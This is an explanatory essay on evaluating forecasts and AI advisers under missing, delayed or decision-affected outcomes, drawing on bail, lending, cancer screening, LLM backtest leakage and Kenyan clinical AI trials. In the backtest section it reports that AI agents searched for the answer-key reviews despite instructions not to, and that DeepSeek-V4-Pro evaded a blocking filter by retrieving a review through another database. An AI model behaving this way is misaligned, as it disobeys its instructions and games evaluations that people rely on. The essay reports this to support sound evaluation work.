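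*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) uses the differences between New York City's judges to estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the city had released everyone. The data cover arraignments, the hearings at which judges set bail, from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 72% of defendants, and 30% of those released later missed court or were rearrested. Without further assumptions about the defendants who were detained, the rate if everyone had been released could be anywhere between about 22% and 50%.

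To narrow this range, the economists imagine a supremely lenient judge who releases nearly everyone. If the court assigned her cases at random, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, but some New York judges release 85% or more of defendants, so the economists estimate how misconduct changes as judges become more lenient and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

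For example, suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants find that 26%, 28% and 30% of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these points reaches 32% at full release, which implies that half of the tenth of defendants detained by even the most lenient judges would commit misconduct if released. If those judges detain only exceptionally dangerous people, the share might be 80% instead, and the overall rate would be 35%. We can't tell from the data which rate is right, because no judge released those people.

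This method needs nearly random assignment, but not the further assumption, made in many studies of judges, that the judges who would release a given defendant are more lenient on average. That assumption can fail because judges may disagree about who is dangerous as well as about how many people to detain. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* argues that it does fail when judges have no strong presumption for or against release and get equally informative signals about both kinds of defendant.

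Arnold and colleagues used an estimate of misconduct risk for each race to compare how often judges released Black and white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. Overall, judges released white defendants at a rate 6.8 percentage points higher than Black defendants. By the researchers' most conservative estimate, discrimination accounted for 4.2 of those points, or 62%, and 87% of judges discriminated against Black defendants. A simple comparison of release rates could not separate discrimination from differences in risk, because the misconduct risk of detained defendants is not recorded.

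Arnold and colleagues then tested how the missing outcomes affect a prediction model. They trained a conventional model on released defendants, using 12 facts about each person's record and current charge. Correcting the model for the missing outcomes of detained defendants reduced its mean squared error across all defendants by about 12.5%. But they had to calculate the error before and after the correction from the same extended trends, so the improvement is not an independent check on the method.

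The conventional model also gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting for missing outcomes hardly changed this gap, so a developer who recovers those outcomes may still have an unfair model. Most of the gap came from the model's inputs, such as prior felony convictions, which were more common among Black defendants even when their potential for misconduct was the same. Adjusting those inputs removed the gap, and the resulting model still had 12.1% less error than the conventional one.

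### Estimating disease risk in untested patients

Doctors don't usually assign mammograms at random, so Balachandar and colleagues needed another source of information about women without one. They studied 54,746 women aged up to 45 in the UK Biobank, a large medical research database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those tested.

Their model bases each woman's risk on seven recorded features, such as genetic risk and age at first period, and on a hidden factor that her doctor may have known about. The researchers assume that higher risk makes a mammogram more likely. Many combinations of hidden risk and testing habits could produce the same records, so they add two constraints.

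One constraint was the overall rate of breast cancer, which they set at 2% using published statistics. Since 3% of the tested half had cancer, the rate among untested women must have been about 1%. A lender could use the same reasoning if it somehow knew that 18% of all applicants would default. If 60 approved borrowers defaulted, the other 120 defaults would have to be among the applicants it refused.

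The researchers also constrained some features to affect testing only through a woman's risk of cancer. Under this constraint, for example, a tall woman would be no more likely to have a mammogram than a short woman with the same risk. The researchers did not apply the constraint to race, deprivation, genetic risk or age, because access to care, missing genetic information and official screening policy could all affect who gets tested.

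To check the model, the researchers divided women into five equal groups by predicted risk. Among tested women, 6.0% of the highest-risk group had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the lowest. Among untested women who came back for a later visit, the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. The AUROC was 0.63 in both sets, which is modest but similar to that of established breast cancer models.

The check on untested women is unusually valuable because most evaluators have no outcomes for such people. But the women who returned may have differed from those who did not, and their cancers appeared after the original ten-year period. The 2% figure could also be slightly wrong for this group, because people who volunteer for medical research may be healthier than average.

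Without the constraint on the overall cancer rate, the model learned that cancer risk rises and then falls with age, which contradicts medical evidence. In the UK, routine screening starts at 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to be at unusually high risk. The model applied their risk to everyone their age.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they cost, whom they put at risk and how much an evaluator has to take on trust.

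| Method | Cost | Ethical difficulty | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random approval or testing | Extra defaults, or the price of the tests | Exposes some people to a risk that the usual decision would have avoided | Staff follow the lottery and record every outcome |
| Natural experiment, such as random assignment to judges | Low if records exist, though it needs many cases | Little new risk, because the decisions have already happened | Assignment is nearly random, and decision-makers affect the outcome only through the decision |
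| Modelling assumption, as in reject inference | Low | A wrong assumption can harm people who are missing from the data | Hidden factors don't matter, or the evaluator knows enough about how they work |
| Bounds | Very low | None | Almost nothing |

An evaluator should start with bounds, because they take little work to calculate and sometimes settle the question. The upper bound of 46% is enough for an investor who only wants to know whether fewer than half of a lender's applicants would default. To find out whether the rate is above 15%, the lender would have to find more data or defend an assumption.

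For small loans, random approval is usually the best way to get that data. The lender can limit its losses by making the loans smaller, although people may repay small loans more reliably than large ones. It can also approve applicants who almost qualified more often than those who fell far short, as long as every applicant has some chance of approval and the lender records that chance. A borrower approved with a probability of 1 in 50 then counts as 50 similar applicants in the estimate. A default can also harm the borrower, through debt collection and a damaged credit record.

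In bail, a lottery would be much harder to defend. Releasing people whom a judge considers dangerous could harm strangers who never agreed to take part, and detaining people at random would take away their liberty just to collect data. Differences between existing judges are therefore the better source, though they can't be used to learn about defendants whom every judge would detain.

A hospital could reasonably offer an extra blood test to a random sample of consenting patients, but random biopsies of people with little sign of disease would be hard to justify. For these people, the hospital could use later diagnoses or a known disease rate, as in the breast cancer study, and report how much the result changes under other plausible assumptions.

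Some outcomes cannot be learned through any acceptable experiment. For example, treatment can make it impossible to observe whether a neurological patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* evaluates predictions for these patients separately, using experts' guesses about recovery, and applies the usual accuracy measures to patients whose outcomes are certain.

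## When outcomes arrive late

Some outcomes are missing only because it is too soon to know them. If a law firm checks its forecasts in July, some of the claims it filed in January will have ended and others will run for years. The claims that end early often differ from the rest, so a score based only on them can be badly wrong.

Suppose the firm takes on 100 claims, half of which will eventually succeed. Insurers pay the strong claims quickly and fight the weak ones. After six months, 80% of the successful claims have closed but only 20% of the unsuccessful ones.

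| | Claims | Closed by six months | Weight for each closed claim | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will succeed | 50 | 40 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 50 |
| Will fail | 50 | 10 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 50 |

Of the 50 closed claims, 40 (80%) succeeded. A lawyer who told every client "80%" would look perfectly calibrated, while one who correctly said "50%" would look far too pessimistic.

To correct this, the firm can weight each closed claim by 1 divided by its chance of having closed by then. The 40 successes then count as 50 claims and the 10 failures also count as 50, which brings the estimated success rate back to 50%.

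The firm has to estimate those chances from older, finished claims, so the correction assumes that the timing hasn't changed. If insurers start rejecting weak claims faster, so that 40% of the failures close within six months, the firm will count 20 closed failures as 100, and its estimated success rate will fall to 33%. If no failures close in the first six months, weighting can't account for them.

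In lending, the bias is usually in the opposite direction. A three-year loan can default in its fourth month, but a borrower who pays on schedule doesn't finish until the third year ends. A lender that evaluates its predictions after one year, using only finished loans, will see mostly defaults.

### Reading every case at the same age

The simplest remedy is a fixed-horizon cohort, in which the evaluator takes every case that began in a certain period and checks each one at the same age. For the forecast "this claim will succeed within 12 months", the firm would check each claim when it is a year old and count any claim still open as not having succeeded in time. It would also leave out every claim less than a year old, even those already won, because including recent wins but not recent open claims would bring the bias back.

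In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found this mistake in questions researchers had used to test AI systems. One dataset kept only questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, but some had much later deadlines, such as "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" That question could resolve early only if the answer was yes. For this reason, at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed any of its possible answers by now.

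A fixed horizon wastes information about recent cases. Survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event, can use that information. Suppose a lender wants to know the two-year default rate on 100 loans. Ten default in their first year. Another 40 have just completed their first year without a default, so their second-year outcomes are unknown. Of the remaining 50, five default in their second year.

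Dividing the 15 defaults by 100 loans gives 15%, which is too low because the 40 newer loans have had only one year to default. Dividing by the 60 loans with a known two-year result gives 25%, which is too high because it includes newer loans only if they defaulted early. Survival analysis takes one year at a time:

share without a default = (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 5/50) = 0.81

The estimated default rate is therefore 19%. This assumes that the newer loans have the same second-year risk as the older ones, which would be wrong if the lender had recently relaxed its standards. Lawsuits need an extra step because they can end in several ways. An evaluator who treated a lost claim as unfinished would wrongly assume it could still succeed.

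### Early measurements that stand for later ones

These methods still need some cases to reach the horizon. When that would take too long, researchers often use a surrogate outcome. A heart drug trial showed that this can be dangerous.

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and by the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Counting extra beats is much quicker than waiting to see who dies. But *Preliminary report* (1989), the first publication from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), pointed out that nobody knew whether the drugs reduced the risk of death.

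CAST enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats a drug could suppress and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. An adviser who recommended these drugs would have scored very well if judged on the number of extra beats.

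In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that a surrogate should meet:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment the patient received should not change the estimated risk. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, but that alone is not enough. In CAST, the drugs would have saved lives if the risk of death had depended only on the number of extra beats, so they must have affected survival in some other way.

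Researchers can test Prentice's condition only in studies that also record the final outcome, and a surrogate that works for one treatment may fail for another. Doctors can also generalize too broadly from a surrogate's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied CAST's result to patients with many heart conditions the trial had not studied.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measurements into a surrogate index. Suppose a careers service wants to know how a new AI adviser will affect clients' earnings ten years later. It uses old records to build a model that predicts ten-year earnings from measurements such as employment, pay and training after one year. It then randomly assigns new clients to the AI adviser or the usual service, waits a year, and compares the two groups' predicted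 earnings.

Suppose the index uses only employment after one year, and the old records show that people with a job at that point earned $15,000 more in year ten than people without one. If the AI adviser raises first-year employment from 60% to 70%, the estimated gain is 10% of $15,000, or $1,500 per client. But if it does so by steering people into jobs with no prospects, their earnings in year ten might fall. Including pay and training in the index would make this easier to detect, though the index would still miss any effect that none of the early measurements picks up. The method also assumes that the relationship in the old records still holds.

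Athey and her colleagues tried the index on a job training experiment in California. They found that with only a year and a half of data, it could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years. That is encouraging for job training, but it is weak evidence about whether the same approach would work for medical or legal advice.

### How backtests leak

A backtest avoids the wait by testing a system on past cases whose outcomes are already known. A bank can do this fairly safely with a simple credit model if it uses only the data it held on the date of each loan. Even then, it must check that nobody has since revised the data. Paleka and colleagues cite research showing that Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures.

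Language models are harder to backtest because their training data may include the outcome. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date for each model, but it is only a rough guide. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year, and it answered that it had no information about one. When they told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. The second answer might have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing in October the possibility of a meeting. Still, the researchers suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

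A search tool can also find the answer. Researchers usually try to prevent this by restricting searches to pages dated before the forecast. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these restrictions on about 390 resolved forecasting questions. Google still returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. Some pages had old publication dates but newer text, such as a missile database that its owners had kept updating. Others showed an old article beside links to recent news.

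El Lahib and colleagues then gave a language model different sets of these pages for 93 yes/no questions. Its Brier score was 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with pages free of later information, both barely better than the 0.25 it would get by forecasting 50% every time. With pages containing strong leaks, it scored 0.108, so the leaks accounted for essentially all of its apparent skill on these questions. A typical backtest would probably be less distorted, because the researchers chose questions with a leaked answer and separated the leaking pages from the rest.

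AI agents choose their own searches, so they may look up the answers they are being tested on. Jung's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* describes a test in which agents had to answer medical questions by weighing the published evidence. The answer key came from Cochrane reviews, in which experts summarise all the research on a question. The agents searched for these reviews even though they had been instructed not to.

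Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) report the full study in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*. They built a filter to block the reviews and scored agents from 0 to 1 on how accurately and completely their answers matched the experts' conclusions. Blocking the reviews lowered every system's score, by between 0.020 and 0.172. The score of the best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, fell from 0.508 to 0.337. The filter also removed some legitimate pages, which may account for a small part of the drop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filter by recalling a review's identification number and using it to retrieve the text from another database, a route the researchers then closed.

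### Checking a backtest for leaks

Evaluators often check for memorised answers by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the questions that resolved earlier. A model's training data becomes less useful for prediction as events get further from its cutoff.

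Zhang and Stadie propose looking for a sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop there. An evaluator can also compare the model with a second one that has not seen the outcomes but whose knowledge fades at a similar rate. If the tested model's Brier score is 0.06 better on older questions than on newer ones, and the second model's is 0.04 better, leakage accounts for the remaining 0.02.

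Even a vague memory of the outcome can make a model look much more accurate than it is. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would give a 40% chance to an event that then happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves its forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09, which is three quarters of the gain from knowing the answer. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth removes a fraction w(2 − w) of the squared error. For a given w, leakage therefore distorts scores most on surprising events, where the forecast would otherwise have had the largest error.

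To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on nearly identical documents, but revealed the outcomes to only one. One document about a question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. The check at the cutoff detected the leak, but its estimate was about twice the true average effect.

Zhang and Stadie also found signs of a leak in GPT-5.5. Its advantage over older OpenAI models, which had made their forecasts before the outcomes were known, was 0.078 larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after. Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and the estimate may be too high, as it was in the test with two copies. Even half of 0.078 would exceed the 0.02 gap that once separated GPT-4.5 from superforecasters on ForecastBench, although the mix of questions was different. They found no significant leakage in five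 other models, but some of their tests could have missed effects as large as 0.05 to 0.10.

Other checks examine the information a model used. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a model's explanation into claims and dates the information behind each one. This can expose a fact from after the forecast date, but it would miss a remembered fact that the model left out of its explanation. For search tools, El Lahib and colleagues recommend using a copy of the web saved before the outcome. Xu and colleagues caution that nobody has established whether results from such copies match live performance.

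### When the model has been replaced

The safest test is to record forecasts before the outcomes exist, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time the outcomes arrive. Jung and colleagues had this problem even without waiting for outcomes, and had to add newer models to their study. One of these, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 with the reviews blocked, well above the earlier best of 0.337.

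The evaluator needs a log of forecasts that nobody can change afterwards. Each entry should give the forecast, its date, the model version, the information the model had, and the rule for deciding the outcome. Running the new model on the old questions can't replace this log, because the model may have learned the answers by then. Some advisers may become legally required to keep such a log.

A log can show which kinds of case are hard to predict, though not how accurate the current model is. If three successive models were all too optimistic about property claims, a law firm would have good reason to check the fourth for the same error. The log also records how long different kinds of claim take to close, which the firm needs to know to weight early results. It can also help show which early measurements predict the final outcome. Old forecasts can help test new models too. Zhang and Stadie's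 evidence about GPT-5.5, for example, depended on an archive of forecasts from its predecessors.

*From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) describes RouteCast, a design for applying this idea to strategic recommendations, such as which product a new company should build first. A language model proposes several plans and breaks each into steps. Each step has a success threshold, a condition for giving up, a cost and a probability. A fixed program then ranks the plans, so persuasive text from the model can't change the ranking.

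For example, suppose a plan's first step costs $20,000 and has a 50% chance of success. Its second costs $100,000 and has a 40% chance of leading to a business worth $1 million. The company pays for the second step only if the first succeeds, so the plan's expected value is

−$20,000 + 0.5 × (−$100,000 + 0.4 × $1,000,000) = $130,000

After freezing the ranking, evaluators would check the steps at set times, such as 30, 90 and 180 days. The results would never alter the original forecast. Developers could use them to improve later versions of the program, but only if a new version did better on resolved cases they had set aside.

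Manchuliantsau also found that leaving out a step can inflate the value the formula gives a plan. If the model omits the second step in this example, the plan's value rises to $480,000 because the formula no longer counts that step's cost and risk. Evaluators therefore need to check that each plan is complete before they freeze it.

There is still little evidence for RouteCast. Manchuliantsau, who is developing a commercial version, tested it on 21 past startups, six of which had succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.756, but the 95% interval ran from 0.471 to 0.980, so it may have done no better than guessing. Dividing the plans into steps did not measurably improve the ranking. A language model assessing the same companies had an AUROC of 0.678 without their names and 0.761 with them, perhaps because it recognised some of the companies.

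No forecasts made in advance have been scored yet. When they are, the 180-day results will be surrogates for long-term success, since a startup can reach every early milestone and fail in its fourth year. The results will also cover only the plans that companies chose to follow.

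## When following the advice changes the outcome

An evaluator can have a complete and timely record of outcomes and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because someone acted on the prediction. Suppose a hospital's software correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating overnight. Nurses check these patients more often and prevent half of the 40 expected deteriorations. Only 20 patients deteriorate, so the estimate seems to be twice the true risk.

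A pessimistic forecast can cause the outcome it predicts. A doctor who expects an unconscious patient never to wake may advise the family to end life support. If they do, the patient dies, and the record matches the forecast whether or not he would have recovered.

### How predictions can make themselves accurate

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that, for one group of borrowers,

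default rate = 10% + 0.5 × predicted default rate

The bank first predicts a 10% default rate, sets its interest rate accordingly, and sees 15% of the borrowers default. It retrains its model, predicts 15%, charges more, and sees 17.5% default. If it keeps retraining, the prediction and the default rate will meet at 20%.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it best fits the data its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In this example, retraining leads to a stable model because each extra point of predicted risk adds only half a point of actual risk. If it added more than a point, the predictions would keep climbing.

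The bank's model gives some borrowers a 20% chance of default, and exactly 20% of them default. But half of those defaults happen only because the bank charged these borrowers more than it would charge people it considered safe. Checking the forecasts against repayment records would not reveal this.

The Brier score also stops rewarding honest forecasts. The accurate forecast of 20% scores 0.16. If the bank instead forecast 0% and set its interest rate to match, only 10% of the borrowers would default, and its score would improve to 0.10 even though the forecast was wrong. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error once its effects on outcomes are included. In this example that model happens to help the borrowers, but a forecaster could also reduce its error by making a bad outcome nearly certain.

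### Accurate models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2025) shows how a medical model can do harm while its measured performance improves. Suppose doctors have always given every patient a demanding cancer treatment. A new model predicts each patient's chance of surviving a year, and the doctors decide to spare patients the treatment if that chance is below 60%.

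| Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors when doctors treat everyone | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 50% | 50 | 20, without treatment |
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 80% | 80 | 80, with treatment |

Under the rule, 30 more patients die because those with the worst prognosis were also benefiting from the treatment. But the model's AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.80, since the two groups' outcomes now differ more. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved.

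Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting with two kinds of patient and one treatment, where doctors who used to treat everyone alike begin to decide by whether a patient's forecast passes a threshold. The harm depends on the doctors withholding the treatment from patients with poor prognoses. If they had used the same forecasts to reserve it for those patients, it would have gone to those who benefited most.

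A calibration check would reveal the problem at first, because the model predicts 50% survival and only 20% of patients survive. But a developer might then retrain the model on the new records. It would then predict 20%, which matches the results and gives doctors even more reason to withhold treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it has not changed survival among patients with the same forecast. For example, half of the patients with a 50% forecast survived before, and half survive afterwards. They conclude that such a model is useless for decisions. This goes slightly too far, because the hospital might have achieved the same survival with less treatment. Still, a hospital that buys a model to save lives should expect the model's calibration to change.

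### Comparison groups without the advice

To separate the quality of a forecast from its effects, an evaluator needs to know what happens when nobody acts on it. Records from before the hospital adopted the software can show this if patients and their care have stayed much the same. The hospital can also run the software for a while without showing clinicians its scores, as in the tests of sepsis alerts.

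Randomising which warnings nurses see can test both the forecast's calibration and the effect of showing it. Suppose the hospital has 200 patients with a 40% forecast of deterioration and shows nurses the warnings for 100 of them, chosen at random. If 40 of the patients with hidden warnings deteriorate, the forecast was calibrated. If only 20 of the patients whose warnings nurses saw deteriorate, the warnings and the nurses' response together prevented 20 deteriorations.

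Hiding warnings from nurses is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether acting on them helps. A hospital that can't install the warning software on every ward at once can also choose the first wards by lottery and use the rest for comparison.

Researchers testing a tool that advises professionals often randomise the professionals instead of the patients, because a doctor may learn from the tool and treat other patients differently. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of such learning at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Among clinicians with an AI tool, the share of visits that initially set off its most serious alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. If these clinicians had also seen the comparison patients, their better habits would have hidden some of the tool's benefit.

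This choice makes a trial larger. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. Statisticians multiply the required number of patients by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 90 patients per clinician, a correlation of only 0.006 is enough to require about 50% more patients.

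### The Kenyan trial

Penda Health later hosted one of the first randomised trials of whether advice from a language model improves patients' health, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. The AI tool was given to 52 of them, and the other 51 worked without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

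The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read an officer's notes during the visit. It showed a green signal if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Officers could ignore its suggestions.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two family physicians then independently reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. Some of these outcomes are partly expert labels, because a physician has to decide whether a prescription was inappropriate.

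Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were 23% lower in the AI group, with an odds ratio of 0.77 and a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. That interval extends from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the result was not statistically significant.

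Physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In the AI group, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for diagnoses and 1.71 times as high for treatment plans. If half of the unassisted diagnoses reached a given rating, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 64% of the assisted ones did.

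### Why adjustment reverses the result

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The most likely explanation is that the groups were spread unevenly across clinics, though Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal. The Kawangware clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the comparison group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. With only about six officers per clinic on average, randomisation could easily produce such imbalances.

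An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

| | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 failures in 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 failures in 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 failures in 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic where failure is more common. The Kenyan analysis avoided this problem by giving each clinic and each officer their own baseline risk. The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate of the tool's effect.

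The individual estimates also favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it seems, because the statistical model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The estimate for a clinic with very few failures would have been close to that average whatever its own results were.

### Ninety patients with no outcome

The researchers could not reach 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group, and left them out of the analysis. These 90 patients were less than 1% of the total, but treatment failure was also rare, with only 196 recorded cases.

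If every missing patient in the comparison group had a treatment failure and no missing patient in the AI group did, the failure rates would be 2.1% with the tool and 2.6% without it. Under the opposite assumption, they would be 3.4% with the tool and 2.0% without it. These are raw rates, so they also reflect the imbalance between clinics. The bounds are consistent with both a benefit and a substantial harm.

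Neither extreme is likely. If 10% of the missing patients in both groups had a treatment failure, five times the usual rate, the failure rates would be about 2.3% and 2.1%, close to the published ones. But the AI group lost twice as many patients, and nobody knows why. The main analysis also excluded 254 patients who had seen more than one officer. With so few failures, a modest difference between the two groups' missing patients could change the result as much as a modest effect of the tool would.

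### Fewer errors and the same outcomes

Korom and colleagues' earlier study covered 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics and randomly assigned officers at each clinic to work with or without the tool. Its main measure was errors, as judged by 108 physicians who read the notes without knowing about the tool. In a random sample of 5,666 visits, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

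The earlier study also recorded how patients felt, and its results agree with the later trial's. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 39% of patients answered these calls, so missing outcomes were a much larger problem than in the trial.

OpenAI funded the earlier study, and several of its employees co-authored it. Penda coached its officers to use the tool and praised those who used it well, an effort that OpenAI describes as crucial for uptake. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 22% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated visits, compared with 13% when physicians rated them.

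Treatment errors were far more common than treatment failures. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 14 visits. If that was a 13% reduction, about 55% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error. In the later trial, about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. Most of the errors physicians found in the notes therefore probably had no recorded effect within two weeks.

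Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, says in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures. The usual formula for comparing two rates shows why the number is so large. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, each group needs

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

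where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates. Suppose that 13% fewer treatment errors led to 13% fewer failures, reducing the rate from 2% to 1.74%. Each group would need about 42,600 patients, or 85,000 in total. The trial's planned design effect of 1.5 raises this to about 128,000, close to Mateen's figure. At 90 patients each, the trial would also need about 1,400 officers.

Trials need far fewer patients to detect larger effects. Agweyu and colleagues aimed to enrol 9,000 patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. If the tool really reduces the odds of failure by 23%, a trial of about 40,000 would probably detect it. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as hospitalisation and death, would take more than 100,000 patients.

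One explanation for the better notes and unchanged outcomes is that the benefit was too small for the trial to detect. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, points out in the University of Birmingham's account that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without treatment. For them, a better diagnosis may make little difference to how they feel two weeks later.

Physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these visits and ignored it in 23.2%. The trial therefore tested the effect of giving officers the tool, which is what a clinic needs to know before buying it. Always following the advice could have a larger or smaller effect.

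The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Physicians who read only the notes can't easily tell whether an officer examined a patient more thoroughly or just wrote more down. The trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure, although some of those comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which cost 4 cents. The clinics recorded what every patient spent, so the trial could detect a small difference in cost more easily than one in health. But the researchers chose the spending analysis after seeing the main results.

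A study in Nigeria gives more direct evidence that notes can mislead. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics write a plan for each patient and then revise it after feedback from a language model (OpenAI's o1-mini, according to the AEA RCT Registry). A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, then judged both versions without knowing which one the model had influenced.

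Health workers changed their planned prescriptions for more than half of the patients after the feedback. Academic physicians who read only the written records preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infections also gave no clear sign that the plans had improved. The model's advice never affected anyone's treatment, so it could not change the results used to judge it. For the same reason, the study could not show whether patients would have fared better if the health workers had acted on the advice.

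### A trial of personal advice

People ask chatbots about careers and relationships as well as health, and they decide for themselves whether to act on the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to answer questions about what they had done and how they felt.

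Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety and other subjects into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the researchers detected no difference between the two groups.

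Nobody checked whether participants had followed the advice. Some may have said yes to please the researchers, or counted something they were going to do anyway. Even in the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is better evidence that people take personal advice seriously than the 75.6% figure alone, though it could also mean that advice about a problem is easier to remember.

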